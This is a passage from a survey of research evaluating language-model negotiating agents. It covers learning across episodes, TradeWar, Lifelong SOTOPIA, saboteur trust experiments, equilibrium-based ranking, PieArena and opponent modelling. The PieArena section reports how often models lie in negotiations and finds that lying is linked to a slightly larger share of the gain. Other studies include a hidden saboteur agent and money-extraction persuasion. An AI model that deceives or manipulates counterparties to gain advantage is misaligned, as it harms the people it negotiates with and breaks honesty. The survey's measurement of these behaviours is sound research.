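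Simply giving a model its history didn't produce much learning. Two Gemini 2.5 Flash models negotiated for 20 episodes in each combination of styles, and the agent usually earned about as much in the last five episodes as in the first five. But the opponent had the same history, so the split could also have stayed the same because both sides improved equally.

### Gains from simulation

The next table shows how much each method added to the model's reward, compared with using the same model without any extra steps. The paper doesn't give the unit, so the numbers are best compared within a column. The margins of error are mostly between 1 and 3.

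| Method | Claude Sonnet 4, buyer | Claude Sonnet 4, seller | Qwen3, buyer | Qwen3, seller | Llama 3.3, buyer | Llama 3.3, seller |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Longer reasoning | +2.02 | −1.47 | −0.42 | +11.18 | – | – |
| Model picks the best of five messages | +0.68 | +2.06 | +4.06 | +18.10 | −1.82 | +10.64 |
| Agent imagines all the simulations in one response | +0.04 | +1.36 | +2.58 | +11.12 | +0.30 | +5.28 |
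| Opponent simulation, candidates drawn independently | −1.16 | +2.78 | +1.60 | +11.62 | −1.78 | −1.28 |
| Opponent simulation, five different strategies | +3.02 | +2.80 | +10.04 | +18.54 | +4.80 | +14.74 |

The full method has the highest average in every column, but it clearly beats the runner-up only for the Qwen3 and Llama buyers. For the Qwen3 seller, a model that picked the best of five messages did almost as well without simulating anything. Without varied candidates, simulation made two of the three buyers do worse than the plain model.

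In a second game, each side starts with 25 units of a resource it values at 0.5 each and 5 units of another it values at 2.5 each. The other side values the two resources the opposite way, so if they swap 25 units for 25, both gain 50. The full method had the highest average in five of six comparisons. Total gains were also highest when both sides used it, so it didn't work only by taking more from the opponent.

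The opponents in these experiments also learned, as they kept the full history and could change their play from one episode to the next. The method also outperformed three opponents with special learning techniques: one received advice from a critic after each episode, one retrieved its most useful past experiences, and one tried to guess the agent's private limit. The method still worked when the researchers drew a new private limit for the opponent in every episode, so the agent wasn't just memorising a price.

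With four candidates, a Gemini agent used about 11 times as many tokens (the units of text a model processes) as the plain model. With ten, it used about 29 times as many for almost no further improvement.

The theoretical guarantee also covers fewer cases than the method does. Liu and colleagues show that smooth fictitious play keeps external regret low even if the opponent's strategy changes, and that the limit on average regret halves each time the number of episodes quadruples. But the guarantee applies only to games with a short list of moves, and external regret doesn't account for how the opponent would have reacted to different play, so it doesn't protect a buyer from a seller that adjusts to each new opening. The results date from February 2026, and newer versions of these models have come out since.

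### TradeWar: agreements that have to work

In the sale game, the agent learns its reward as soon as the talks end. *TradeWar* (Kong, Yang and Hou, 2026) delays that feedback. Six simulated countries trade over five years and can negotiate only in the first quarter of each year. Two countries bargain for up to 50 rounds, then decide separately whether to sign.

A program converts a signed agreement into tariffs or import shares. It checks that the two countries trade the product in the stated direction and that the shares are possible, and it discards invalid terms. A valid term affects other countries too. For example, if an importer buys 20%, 50% and 30% of a product from three suppliers and raises the first supplier's share to 30%, the other two shares fall to 43.75% and 26.25%.

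The exporter may still be unable to deliver. If it can produce 100 units and two customers with equal priority request 90 and 60, they receive 60 and 40. At the end, the program scores each country on an Economic Health Index, where each component runs from 0 to 1:

score = 100 × (0.20 × growth + 0.15 × employment + 0.15 × inflation + 0.20 × trade balance + 0.15 × export targets + 0.15 × import targets).

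For example, 1% growth scores 0.4, 5% unemployment 0.8 and 5% inflation 0.5. If the country also has a trade imbalance of 4% of GDP (0.6) and meets half of its export target (0.5) and 60% of its import target (0.6), its overall score is 56. A trade surplus lowers the score as much as a deficit of the same size. The designers chose the weights, and different weights could change the ranking.

Kong and colleagues also built an agent called TACTIC that carries lessons from one episode to the next. It records who agreed to what and what was delivered. Fixed rules update its ratings of each partner's trustworthiness, predictability and willingness to concede. A language model then works out why a deal failed and writes a short lesson. The next plan specifies a product, a main demand, a limit on concessions and a fallback.

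In one early episode, TACTIC asked for a larger share of a partner's vehicle imports and got almost nothing. In a later episode it asked for a larger share of machinery imports instead, combined with a small tariff cut. The unmet part of its machinery target fell from 22% to 9%, and its score rose from about 58 to 62.

The next table compares TACTIC with simpler agents. All the language-model agents ran on GPT-4o mini, a small and now old model. The cross-play score is each agent's average against the other agent types. The last column averages the final three of 20 consecutive episodes, with three repetitions.

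| Agent | Proposals accepted | Cross-play score | End of 20 episodes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random choices | 15% | 38.4 | – |
| Step-by-step reasoning | 75% | 57.1 | – |
| Reasoning and memory within an episode | 80% | 60.2 | 62.5 |
| TACTIC, nothing carried over | – | – | 65.2 |
| TACTIC | 85% | 68.8 | 73.2 |

TACTIC's score rose from 58.2 in the first three episodes to 73.2 in the last three, but learning probably doesn't explain all of this. The version without memory of earlier episodes also improved, from 58.4 to 65.2. The later episodes may have been easier, or the rise may be due to chance. The 8-point difference between the two versions in the last three episodes is a better estimate of what TACTIC gained from its memory than its full 15-point rise.

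In all 20 episodes, the opponent was the step-by-step reasoning agent, which also carried nothing over from one episode to the next. TACTIC could therefore keep repeating a successful tactic without the opponent learning to counter it. Kong and colleagues warn that because they designed TACTIC and the test together, its advantage may not transfer to simpler bargaining with immediate feedback.

### Lifelong SOTOPIA: 40 episodes with the same person

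*LIFELONG-SOTOPIA* (Goel and Zhu, 2025) puts pairs of SOTOPIA characters through 40 consecutive episodes. The scenarios suit the characters' relationship, and each episode gives both of them new private goals. Some episodes are unrelated, while others build on earlier ones. For example, a friend who has already donated to one charity may be less willing to donate to the next.

Both characters remember earlier episodes. In the simplest version, they receive the complete transcripts. With this memory, the goal scores of GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 and Llama 3.1 all fell over the chain of episodes, and GPT-4o's fell most. The models sometimes confused themselves with the other character or pursued a goal from an earlier scenario. The drop therefore seems to come mainly from long, confusing prompts rather than from an opponent that had learned to exploit the models.

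Replacing each transcript with a summary of 200 to 300 words largely fixed the problem. The summary covers what happened, which negotiation techniques either side used, and what the character learned about the other character. With these summaries, GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 kept near-perfect scores, while Llama 3.1 still declined a little. In a separate comparison, summaries of 50 or 1,000 words worked less well than summaries of 300.

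An agent could do well in most episodes by treating each one as new, so these high scores didn't prove that the models were using their memories. Goel and Zhu therefore wrote five harder scenarios that depend on earlier events. The models' goal scores dropped sharply, to between 6.6 and 6.9. GPT-4o scored 6.9 with summaries and 5.9 with no memory, so memory raised its score by only one point.

People who played the same chains against a language model kept high scores throughout, including in the harder scenarios. In one episode, a person learned that the other character was a graphic designer with a lot of drawings to do. Much later, the person needed to borrow $3,000 and offered to help with the drawings in exchange for part of the income. The character agreed to pay $2,000, compared with its usual offer of $500.

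The comparison with people may exaggerate the gap. In several of the harder scenarios, the goals conflict directly. In one, for example, one side has to get a quiz answer from a friend who wants to keep it secret. Two models can't both score highly in these scenarios, while a person only has to do better than a model. GPT-4 judged the episodes, and it had already rated believability too generously late in the chain, so Goel and Zhu had to add a checklist of common failures. The models are also from 2024, and newer ones may handle long transcripts much better.

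Later systems organise their memories more carefully. In an example from *EvolveMAS* (2026), a buyer in a SOTOPIA negotiation keeps a profile of the seller, which notes that the seller responds to concrete terms, and a separate list of tactics drawn from past results. Memories of one opponent can help an agent against the next, though they could also mislead it. *From Player to Master* (2026) tested an agent with a specially trained memory in limit hold'em, a form of poker. The agent averaged 3.26 against a new opponent after five games with a different one, compared with 2.03 when it started afresh and −1.36 without memory.

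### Trust and reputation

An agent can also carry a simple judgement of whom to trust from one negotiation to the next. Sarker, Choudhury and colleagues (2026), in *Knowing Whom to Trust is not Enough*, had five parties negotiate 20 different projects in a row. One party secretly wanted every negotiation to fail. A deal needed four of the five votes, and each project had at least one deal that all four honest parties could accept, so they could always reach a deal without the saboteur.

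After each negotiation, every party rated the others from 0 to 1, and only these ratings carried over to the next negotiation. By the fifth negotiation in the main setting, the honest parties rated the saboteur lowest in at least 82.5% of assessments. But the ratings alone didn't significantly increase the number of deals. In a second setting, Grok 4.1 Fast agents reached a deal in 45.5% of negotiations without ratings and 35.5% to 45% with them. When the prompt also explained how to use the ratings, the highest deal rate was 68.5%.

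To check that the improvement didn't come from more accurate ratings, the researchers gave the guided agents the ratings that unguided agents had produced. The deal rate still rose by 16.5 to 30.5 percentage points. This is another case of the knowing-doing gap. The guidance helped Gemini 2.5 Flash agents little or not at all, however, although they also identified the saboteur well.

Reputation may influence language models less than direct experience does. *CoopEval* (2026) found that repeated play with the same partner sustained cooperation much better than information about a player's past did. The models even cooperated less with players who had cooperated in the previous round than with players who had no record.

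### Which opponents learn

| Test | What carries over | Does the opponent learn? |
|---|---|---|
| Liu, Wang and colleagues | Full transcripts and results | Yes |
| TradeWar, 20-episode test | TACTIC's records, partner ratings and lessons | No |
| Lifelong SOTOPIA | Transcripts or summaries | Yes, both characters have a memory |
| Sarker and colleagues | Trust ratings | Only through the ratings, and the saboteur's instructions never change |

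With a fixed opponent, it is easier to tell whether the agent is learning but impossible to tell whether it is becoming predictable. For example, the buyer in the ten car sales would have kept its 50% share if the seller had gone on asking 3,800.

When both sides learn, the agent's score depends on which side learns faster, and a flat score could mean that both improved or that neither did. An evaluator can tell these cases apart by saving each side's memory after every episode. If the agent scores higher with its memory from episode 20 than with its memory from episode 1 against the same saved opponent, the agent has learned something useful. If the agent with its episode 1 memory scores lower against the opponent saved after episode 20 than against the one saved after episode 1, the opponent has learned.

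## PieArena and the problem of ranking negotiators

Evaluators usually rank negotiating agents by having them all play each other and comparing their average scores. But these averages depend on which other agents take part, so an agent can move up or down the ranking without changing how it negotiates.

### The same agents in a different pool

Suppose agents negotiate in pairs over how to divide 100 points. When a hard agent meets a soft one, the hard agent gets 80 and the soft one 20. Two soft agents get 50 each. Two hard agents never agree, so both get nothing. If a fraction h of the opponents are hard, the average scores are

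- hard agent: 80 × (1 − h)
- soft agent: 20 × h + 50 × (1 − h).

| Opponents that are hard | Hard agent's average | Soft agent's average |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 64 | 44 |
| 60% | 32 | 32 |
| 80% | 16 | 26 |

The hard agent leads while fewer than 60% of opponents are hard, and the soft agent leads above that. An organiser can reverse the ranking by accident, for example by entering five versions of the same stubborn model. The organiser may also have little control over the pool. Participants wrote the agents' prompts in the competition that Vaccaro, Caosun and colleagues (2025) ran for *Advancing AI Negotiations*, which included over 180,000 negotiations.

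### Scoring agents at an equilibrium

One solution is to treat the choice of agent as a game, called a meta-game. The evaluators have every pair of agents negotiate many times and record the average payoffs in a table. They then find an equilibrium, a mix of agents in which no player would gain by switching agents. In the example, the equilibrium is 60% hard and 40% soft, and both types earn 32. The evaluators score each agent against this mix instead of against whichever agents entered. Adding copies of the hard agent no longer changes the result, because the original and its copies split the 60%.

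An agent's regret in a meta-game is the equilibrium payoff minus what the agent earns against the equilibrium mix. This differs from regret over repeated episodes. Suppose a third, firm agent always insists on half. It gets 50 from soft agents and from copies of itself, but never reaches a deal with hard agents. Against the 60–40 mix it earns 0.4 × 50 = 20, so its regret is 12. The hard and soft agents have no regret.

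However, a game can have several equilibria. If everyone uses the firm agent, everyone earns 50 and nobody gains by switching. A hard agent would earn nothing there, so its regret is 50. It therefore ranks joint first at one equilibrium and last at the other.

In *Measuring Competition and Cooperation in LLM Bargaining*, Smithline, Mascioli and colleagues applied this method to agents dividing a set of items that the two sides valued differently. The pool consisted of nine language-model variants, agents trained by reinforcement learning, and agents following simple rules. At equilibrium, OpenAI's o3-mini and GPT-4o had the lowest exploitability and the best trade-off between total value and fairness. One fairness measure was envy-freeness, meaning that neither side would rather have the other's items. A rigid strategy called "Tough" exposed systematic weaknesses in the Gemini and Claude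 models. A tournament with only language models might have missed these weaknesses if none of the models bargained as rigidly. The models are from 2024 and early 2025, so the ranking is out of date.

The equilibrium still depends on which agents are available. *Sequential LLM Release Facilitates Manipulation in Regulated Markets* (2026) takes recorded payoffs for 13 models and computes a separate equilibrium for each set of available models. A new release can therefore change which of the older models is worth using, even though the older models have not changed.

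### PieArena's cases and models

In 2024, Davidson and colleagues had six models negotiate against themselves and each other. Only the closed-source models could complete the negotiations, and even the strongest sometimes lost to weaker ones. According to Zhu and colleagues, Davidson's team also called for a measure of underlying skill, such as the Elo ratings used in chess. PieArena provides such a measure, using six business-school cases.

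| Case | What the parties negotiate | Who plays |
|---|---|---|
| SnyderMed | A job offer with several issues | Models in self-play, and pairs of students |
| Hire Talent | A job offer with seven issues | Models in cross-play, and students against GPT-5 |
| IP License | A licence for an invention | Models in cross-play |
| Service Quote | The price of a service | Models in cross-play |
| Main Street | The price of a small property | Students against GPT-5 |
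| Site Purchase | A sale where no deal is possible | Models in self-play, for screening |

In the licence case, some payments depend on whether the invention wins approval. The two sides disagree about how likely that is, so a conditional payment can suit both better than a fixed one. Suppose the inventor thinks approval is 80% likely and the company thinks it's 50% likely. A promise of $100,000 on approval is worth $80,000 to the inventor, but the company expects it to cost $50,000. Both would prefer that promise to a guaranteed payment of $65,000.

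Zhu and colleagues started with 326 chat models from OpenRouter, a service that gives access to models from many developers. They dropped models that didn't run reliably, then models that failed to walk away from Site Purchase, and then models that couldn't reach a valid deal in the SnyderMed job offer that was better for both sides than no deal. They also removed near-identical versions of the same model and added some models released during the study, ending up with 13.

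In the impossible case described in an early version of the paper, a buyer wants to redevelop a famous house and keep the plans secret. The seller will sell only if the buyer discloses the plans and the house stays residential. No price can resolve this conflict, but weaker agents kept haggling over the price.

The screening makes the tournament more meaningful, because no model gets a high score just by playing opponents that can't follow the rules. But the ranking covers only screened models, so even the one that finishes last in PieArena has passed tests that many others failed.

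In each cross-play case, every model negotiated with each of the 12 others six times in each role, for a total of 144 negotiations per model. Zhu and colleagues ran the whole tournament twice, once with the plain models and once with added planning software.

### Estimating skill from shares of the gain

A common way to rank players is the Bradley–Terry model. It gives each player a skill number and predicts the probability of a win from the difference between two players' numbers. This would throw away a lot of information in a negotiation, because 51% and 95% of the gain would both count as a win. Zhu and colleagues therefore predict the share itself:

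expected share of side 1 = 1 / (1 + e^(−η))

η = (skill of side 1 − skill of side 2) + order + role.

The order term has the same size in every case, and its sign depends on which side speaks first. The role term varies by case, because a case can favour one side, such as the buyer. The method fixes one model's skill at zero and finds the values that best fit all the negotiations at once. Elo ratings, by contrast, change after every match, so they depend on the order in which the matches are processed.

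In Service Quote, the role term was 0.47 in favour of one side, and speaking first changed η by −0.11. For two equally skilled models without added planning, the favoured side's expected share is

- speaking first: η = 0.47 − 0.11 = 0.36, so 59%
- speaking second: η = 0.47 + 0.11 = 0.58, so 64%.

If a ranking ignores roles, this advantage could look like skill. In PieArena, however, every model plays both roles equally often, so the advantage largely cancels out even without the correction. The correction probably helps mainly by making the estimate more precise.

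Zhu and colleagues tested the model on negotiations they had not used to fit it. Its predicted shares were off by 13.8 percentage points on average, compared with 15.9 without the order and role terms and 16.9 for Elo ratings.

The model also estimates how much results vary in each case. For two equally matched language models, the standard deviation of the share is about 28 percentage points in the Hire Talent job offer and 14 in Service Quote. A single job negotiation is therefore very weak evidence of which language model is better. Over 144 negotiations, the standard error of the average share falls to about 2 points (28/√144 ≈ 2.3).

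The formula applies only to talks that end in a deal, because without one there is no gain to share. In the example with 100 points, the hard agent takes 80% of every deal it makes with a soft one, so the formula gives it a skill lead of ln(80/20) ≈ 1.4 no matter how many hard agents are in the pool. The ranking is stable only because the formula ignores the failed talks between hard agents.

PieArena separately reports deal rates, which ranged from 78.9% for ERNIE 4.5 to 96.5% for Grok 4.1 Fast. Multiplying each model's average share by its deal rate, as in TERMS-Bench's surplus efficiency, moves Gemini 2.5 Flash from ninth to eleventh, because it closed only 84.3% of its negotiations. The rest of the order barely changes.

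### Different winners in different cases

The next table shows eight of the 13 models, run without added planning. The results are from February 2026, and OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have released newer models since. "Several issues" combines the Hire Talent job offer and the licence.

| Model | Share, several issues | Share, one price | Lie rate, all cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 58.9% | 44.7% | 26.8% |
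| Gemini 3 Pro | 56.1% | 52.1% | 39.9% |
| GPT-5 | 55.7% | 63.1% | 22.6% |
| Grok 4 | 51.7% | 52.8% | 11.3% |
| GPT-5.2 | 49.8% | 51.0% | 33.9% |
| Grok 3 Mini | 44.8% | 45.2% | 5.8% |
| ERNIE 4.5 | 42.4% | 36.0% | 22.6% |
| o4-mini-high | 36.5% | 51.3% | 19.7% |

GPT-5 had the highest average share across the three cases, at 58.2%. Claude Opus 4.5 ranked first when the parties negotiated several issues but eleventh when they negotiated a single price. PieArena used two cases with several issues and one price case. If it had used one case with several issues and two price cases, Claude Opus 4.5 would have ranked lower overall. The ranking therefore depends on the choice of cases as well as the choice of opponents.

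GPT-5.2 also did worse than the older GPT-5, although it was the only model that always calculated its own payoff correctly. GPT-4.1 did so only 5.4% of the time, yet its average share of 48.1% was close to GPT-5.2's 50.2%. Arithmetic seems to matter less than one might expect, perhaps because an agent that knows roughly which terms it prefers can still ask for them.

### What added planning changed

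In the version with planning, each agent takes two private steps before every message. It first updates a record of both sides' offers and the opponent's limits and apparent priorities, marking which of these are guesses. It then writes a short plan with a goal, tactics and a proposed offer.

In one job negotiation, a recruiter offered a signing bonus of $40,000 and later went back to $25,000. The candidate's record listed $40,000 as the best offer so far. The candidate planned to ask for that amount again and settle for no less than $35,000 in that round. In its next message, it reminded the recruiter of the earlier offer and promised to sign the same day.

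Planning helped weaker models most. In self-play on the SnyderMed job offer, six of the 13 plain models found significantly less joint value than the student pairs, who achieved 87.4% of the maximum. With planning, none did significantly worse than the students, and five did significantly better. The table shows the average joint value for five models, with the number of verified deals out of 20 in brackets.

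| Model | Without planning | With planning |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 96.0% (19) | 97.0% (19) |
| Grok 3 | 85.4% (19) | 96.2% (15) |
| GPT-4.1 | 80.5% (18) | 89.5% (16) |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 80.0% (19) | 90.3% (20) |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 75.4% (20) | 86.0% (12) |

These averages cover only verified deals. With planning, Gemini 2.5 Flash reached better deals but far fewer of them. If every negotiation without a verified deal counts as zero, planning lowers its average from 75% to 52% and Grok 3's from 81% to 72%, but still raises Claude Opus 4.5's from 76% to 90%. With only 20 negotiations each, these comparisons are rough, but the claim that planning raises weaker models to the students' level holds only for the deals they complete.

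In cross-play over several issues, ERNIE 4.5 rose from twelfth to seventh and Grok 3 Mini from eleventh to eighth, while Claude Opus 4.5's average share fell from 58.9% to 50.8%. Both sides had the planning software, and the average share over all models is always about 50%, so a model that improves less than its opponents gets a smaller share. The drop therefore doesn't show that planning made Claude a worse negotiator.

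Planning also made some models worse at arithmetic. Claude Sonnet 4.5 calculated its payoff correctly 80.0% of the time without planning and 56.8% with it. Zhu and colleagues suggest that the extra notes overload models that already have a long case description and transcript to process.

*Scaling Laws for Strategic Interactions* found that larger reasoning budgets don't reliably improve bargaining results either. It compares more than 30 models in over 5,000 games about dividing items, agreeing on treaties and setting a shared budget. More capable models increased the joint gain, but they also took more of it from weaker opponents.

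### GPT-5 against MBA students

Zhu and colleagues also had students from a business school's MBA negotiation courses play against GPT-5. In the first experiment, held during the final lecture, the students sold a small property to GPT-5 and negotiated only the price. In the 68 sessions used for the main analysis, GPT-5 captured 60.3% of the gain and the students 39.7%. GPT-5 did significantly better than the students with or without planning, and planning did not significantly change its share.

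This is a clear lead, but the students were always the sellers, so the experiment can't separate skill from role. In Service Quote, the role alone gave one of two equally skilled models about 62% of the gain. Main Street is a different case and may not favour the buyer. To find out, the researchers would need sessions in which GPT-5 sells and the students buy.

The second experiment was a take-home assignment based on the seven-issue job offer. The students had just received extra teaching on how to trade one issue against another, and GPT-5 used the planning software. This time the roles were balanced. In 40 sessions, the students captured 53.8% of the gain and GPT-5 captured 46.2%, but the difference was not significant.

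Zhu and colleagues conclude that GPT-5 can compete with trained negotiators. The job-offer result is consistent with both this conclusion and a real advantage for the students. If the students' results varied as much as the models' did in the same case, the margin of error on their 53.8% average is about 9 points either way, so their true average could be over 60%.

The two experiments also cannot show that people are better at complex deals than at price haggling, because the case, roles, setting and preparation all differed between them. The participants were graduate students at one university, who may not perform like professional negotiators, although Zhu and colleagues cite earlier research that found the two groups comparable.

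### Lying and earning more

PieArena also measures how often agents lie. A judge model that isn't given the identities of the negotiating models produces the scores, which Zhu and colleagues checked against those of other judge models and human annotators. Among the plain models, lie rates ranged from 5.8% for Grok 3 Mini to 39.9% for Gemini 3 Pro.

Many models lied more when haggling over one price than when negotiating several issues. Claude Sonnet 4.5's lie rate rose from 23.3% to 50.4%, and o4-mini-high's rose from 6.4% to 46.8%. The researchers' explanation is that an agent arguing about a single price has to rely on things the other side can't check, such as its costs or a rival quote. But Gemini 3 Pro's lie rate fell from 47.9% to 24.0%.

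To test whether lying helps negotiators, Zhu and colleagues analysed 3,270 multi-issue deals in which both sides gained. They compared each side's share of the gain with the difference in lie rates, controlling for the models playing, the case and whether the models used planning. The side that lied more tended to get a larger share. A one-unit difference in lie rates was associated with an extra 3.2 percentage points of the gain, and a difference of one standard deviation with an extra 1.9 points.

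This effect is statistically significant but small. Gemini 3 Pro's average lie rate in these cases was 0.41 higher than Grok 4's, which would correspond to only 1.3 points. The analysis can't show that the lies caused the higher share, since an agent that bargains aggressively may both lie more and hold out for more. It also leaves out failed talks, so it would miss any loss from lies that drove the other side away.

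The judge also rated each side's reputation, and the side with the better reputation tended to get less (1.8 points per standard deviation). PieArena has no repeated negotiations, so it can't test whether a poor reputation would hurt an agent in later negotiations.

### Separate skills for separate roles

PieArena's formula gives each model one skill number for both roles, which works only if models that are good in one role are also good in the other. *AREG* (Sakhawat, Anonta and Fahim, 2026) tested this with a game in which one model tries to persuade another to hand over money. The correlation between persuading and resisting was 0.33, so success at one only weakly predicted success at the other. The model being asked for money generally had the advantage. Asking in small steps worked better than asking once, and demanding proof was a better defence than refusing outright.

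The same problem appears in *GLEE* (2024), a collection of economic games between two players called Alice and Bob. The model with the best overall results isn't always the best choice, and one model ranked only 11th of 13 when playing Alice. When both sides could choose their models in the bargaining games, Alice's best choice was Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Bob's was Claude 3.7 Sonnet.

Newsroom America's *Yale Analysis of 15,000 Simulated Negotiations* (2026), published on 5 December, describes a larger comparison of five leading models by role but doesn't name the models or the winner. The study is very probably *Training Language Models for Bilateral Trade with Private Information*, which a mostly Yale-based team published in April and which has the same number of negotiations and models. If so, the "leading" models are from the first half of 2025 and all have newer successors.

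In the April study, each model played buyer and seller against every model, including itself. The seller always posted the first price. All 25 pairings negotiated the price of the same 600 products, and for 200 of them no deal was possible. The table shows the results for the other 400. The last two columns take failed talks into account.

| Model | Share as buyer | Share as seller | Share × deal rate, buyer | Share × deal rate, seller |
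|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 47.2% | 77.0% | 46.3% | 73.6% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 44.9% | 72.6% | 43.4% | 66.6% |
| DeepSeek V3 | 35.1% | 49.6% | 33.1% | 45.7% |
| GPT-4.1 | 34.1% | 57.7% | 32.1% | 54.9% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 24.3% | 57.6% | 21.0% | 54.7% |

A single skill number would describe OpenAI's o3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro well, since they ranked first and second in both roles, but not the other models. DeepSeek V3, for example, ranked third as a buyer and last as a seller.

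Sellers captured 63% of the gain on average. The researchers attribute this to the seller's first move, but the price information may also have helped. Both sides could look up a product's historical price range, and the seller's limit was always at least 10% below the bottom of that range. For example, if a product used to cost between $100 and $200, the seller's limit was between $60 and $90. Any price within the historical range was therefore profitable for the seller.

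The opponent mattered about as much as the role. As a seller, o3 captured 88.4% of the gain against Gemini 2.5 Flash but 67.7% against a copy of itself. A pool with more buyers like Gemini 2.5 Flash would make o3 look even stronger.

o3 also didn't pay for its high share with failed talks, as the hard agent in the 100-point example does. Its first asking price was about three times its limit, compared with about twice for the other models, but it then came down quickly. It closed 95.6% of the possible deals as a seller and 98.0% as a buyer, the highest rates in both roles. Gemini 2.5 Flash conceded fastest as a buyer and still closed the fewest deals in that role, at 86.4%. With only five models, these patterns can't show which tactic caused which result.

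Some of o3's opponents agreed to deals that cost them money. When no price could satisfy both sides' limits and o3 was the buyer, GPT-4.1 sold below its own limit in 11.5% of negotiations and Gemini 2.5 Flash in 9.5%, while copies of o3 never did. The ranking by share leaves these negotiations out because there was no gain to divide.

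## Knowing what the opponent wants, and acting on it

A good opponent model should be especially useful when a deal has many terms. A seller who knows that the buyer wants a luxury interior and hardly cares about the delivery date can offer the interior in exchange for a higher price. TERMS-Bench can't test this kind of trade, because price is its only term.

### A car sale with ten terms

*Counterparty Modeling is Not Strategy* (Cosentino, Shekkizhar and colleagues, 2026), which Salesforce published in May, tests whether language models make such trades. Two copies of Qwen3-235B negotiate the sale of a car and have to settle the price, delivery time, down payment, trade-in value, model, colour, interior, warranty, service plan and accessories.

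Each side's score for a contract is a weighted sum of its terms. The weights are private and random, although some preferences are fixed. For example, the buyer always wants a lower price. Scores range from 0 for the worst contract the side could sign to 1 for its ideal contract. No deal also scores 0, so almost any contract beats walking away.

An informed agent receives a list that sorts the opponent's preferences into critical, important and flexible, but it doesn't see the weights. Its instructions describe the opponent's critical items as leverage and advise it to demand something in return for them. The researchers ran 100 trials in each of four conditions.

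| Who has the other side's list | Buyer's score | Seller's score | No deal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0.650 | 0.446 | 13% |
| Buyer | 0.666 | 0.440 | 12% |
| Seller | 0.719 | 0.402 | 22% |
| Both | 0.729 | 0.419 | 14% |

Giving the seller the buyer's priorities raised the buyer's score by 0.069 and lowered the seller's by 0.044. When only the buyer was given the opponent's priorities, its score rose by 0.016.

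The buyer's gain of 0.069 is more than three times its standard error, but the seller's loss is only 1.7 times its standard error, so the loss could be due to chance. In a replication with DeepSeek-R1, the buyer gained 0.070 and the seller lost only 0.016. The experiments show that the list didn't help the seller, but they don't show that it did any harm.

The averages can't include failed talks as zeros, because the standard errors are too small. If failed talks were counted as zeros, giving the seller the list would lower the seller's average from 0.39 to 0.31 and barely change the buyer's, from 0.57 to 0.56. However, the failure rate varies a lot between runs. With no lists, 13% of the talks failed in the first run and only 5% in the second.

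### Measuring concessions and own gain

To find out where the advantage went, Cosentino and colleagues compared each offer with the same agent's previous one. A language model first read the agent's reasoning and listed what the agent believed the opponent wanted. Two measures then describe the change in the offer:

- concession = sum of max(0, direction the opponent wants × change in the term), over the terms in the agent's beliefs
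- own gain = average of (direction the agent wants × change in the term), over the agent's own top priorities.

A direction is +1 if a party wants more of a term and −1 if it wants less, and changes are expressed as fractions of the term's range. If a seller believes that the buyer wants a lower price and lowers it by 0.2, its concession is the buyer's direction times the change, (−1) × (−0.2) = 0.2. The seller itself wants a high price, a low trade-in value and late delivery. If it changes only the price, its gain averaged over the three terms is (−0.2 + 0 + 0)/3 = −0.07. If it also cuts the trade-in value by 0.3, its gain is (−0.2 + 0.3 + 0)/3 = 0.03, so it has received something in return for the concession.

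When the agents conceded, their gain was usually close to zero or negative. In conditions where only one side had a list, that side tended to get the least in return for its concessions. Sellers generally moved towards what they believed the buyer wanted. Qwen buyers moved away from what they believed the seller wanted, while DeepSeek buyers were more accommodating.

Own gain is a rough measure because it counts all the top priorities equally. If price has a weight of 0.5 and trade-in value a weight of 0.1, the seller in the example loses 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.10 on price and gains only 0.1 × 0.3 = 0.03 on trade-in value, although its own gain is positive. A seller that opens very high and comes down slowly would also have a negative own gain at every step, even if it ended with an excellent deal.

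The final contracts are better evidence that sellers made concessions without getting much in return. When the two sides wanted different options for the model, interior, warranty or service plan, the buyer got its choice in 63% to 91% of cases. These terms make up more than half of the buyer's score, while price makes up only 17%. Yet sellers who conceded on the model or interior got almost the same price as sellers who didn't, differing by less than $1,000 on average.

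In 123 sedan sales, the final price was much more closely related to the first price anyone proposed than to how much either side cared about price. GPT-4 had followed opening prices in a similar way in NegotiationArena. The researchers would have to assign opening prices at random to prove that they cause the final price.

### Making the agents plan a trade

Cosentino and colleagues then required both agents to fill in a template before each offer, naming something to concede, something to demand in return, and the resulting package.

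| Condition | Buyer's score | Seller's score | Distance from an efficient deal | No deal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No lists, no template | 0.650 | 0.450 | 0.084 | 5% |
| No lists, template | 0.667 | 0.414 | 0.095 | 5% |
| Both lists, no template | 0.725 | 0.440 | 0.053 | 13% |
| Both lists, template | 0.696 | 0.463 | 0.058 | 20% |

The template didn't make deals more efficient. It may also have caused more talks between informed agents to fail, but the seven-point difference is within the variation between runs. In one negotiation, the buyer offered a 15% down payment in exchange for a $7,000 trade-in allowance. The seller replied by offering accessories if the allowance went back to $5,000. Each package made sense by itself, but the seller's removed the higher allowance that the buyer had asked for in return for the down payment.

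The lists made deals more efficient, reducing the distance from the nearest Pareto-efficient contract from 0.084 to 0.053. The models therefore used the information to create value, but the side that had it didn't reliably claim more value.

### Beliefs that agents have to work out

The informed agents were given the opponent's priorities in their instructions, and their reasoning traces showed that they understood them. By the middle of the talks, more than 70% of informed buyers' stated beliefs about the seller matched one of its top five priorities. This is evidence that the agents could recall and use a list, but much weaker evidence of how well they could work out the priorities themselves.

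Li, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Mind or Message?*, tested this in 160 negotiations between two families of models over five issues. The agents had to infer the opponent's preferences from the conversation, and afterwards they identified its top priority only 51.2% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing. They reached a deal in 96.2% of negotiations but lost 20.5% of the available joint value, while a random choice from the packages acceptable to both sides would have lost 24.1%. On one issue, both sides wanted the same outcome, but 76.6% of deals did not include it.

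The agents also assumed that others shared their preferences. Li and colleagues gave a model that hadn't taken part in the negotiation the finished transcript and its own private points table. The model identified a negotiator's top priority 66.6% of the time when its table matched that negotiator's preferences, and 51.6% of the time when its table opposed them. The transcript was the same in both cases, so the difference of 15 percentage points came from the model's own preferences.

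An agent can misread the opponent, or read the opponent correctly and still make a poor offer (the knowing-doing gap). Sobotka, Karabag and Topcu (2026), in *Why Do LLMs Struggle in Strategic Play?*, looked for both failures in games where two players repeatedly choose between two moves. They trained a simple program to estimate the opponent's strategy from a language model's internal activity. The best reply to this estimate would have earned more than the model's own play in about 95% of games. Adding the estimate to the model's prompt didn't reliably raise its payoffs.

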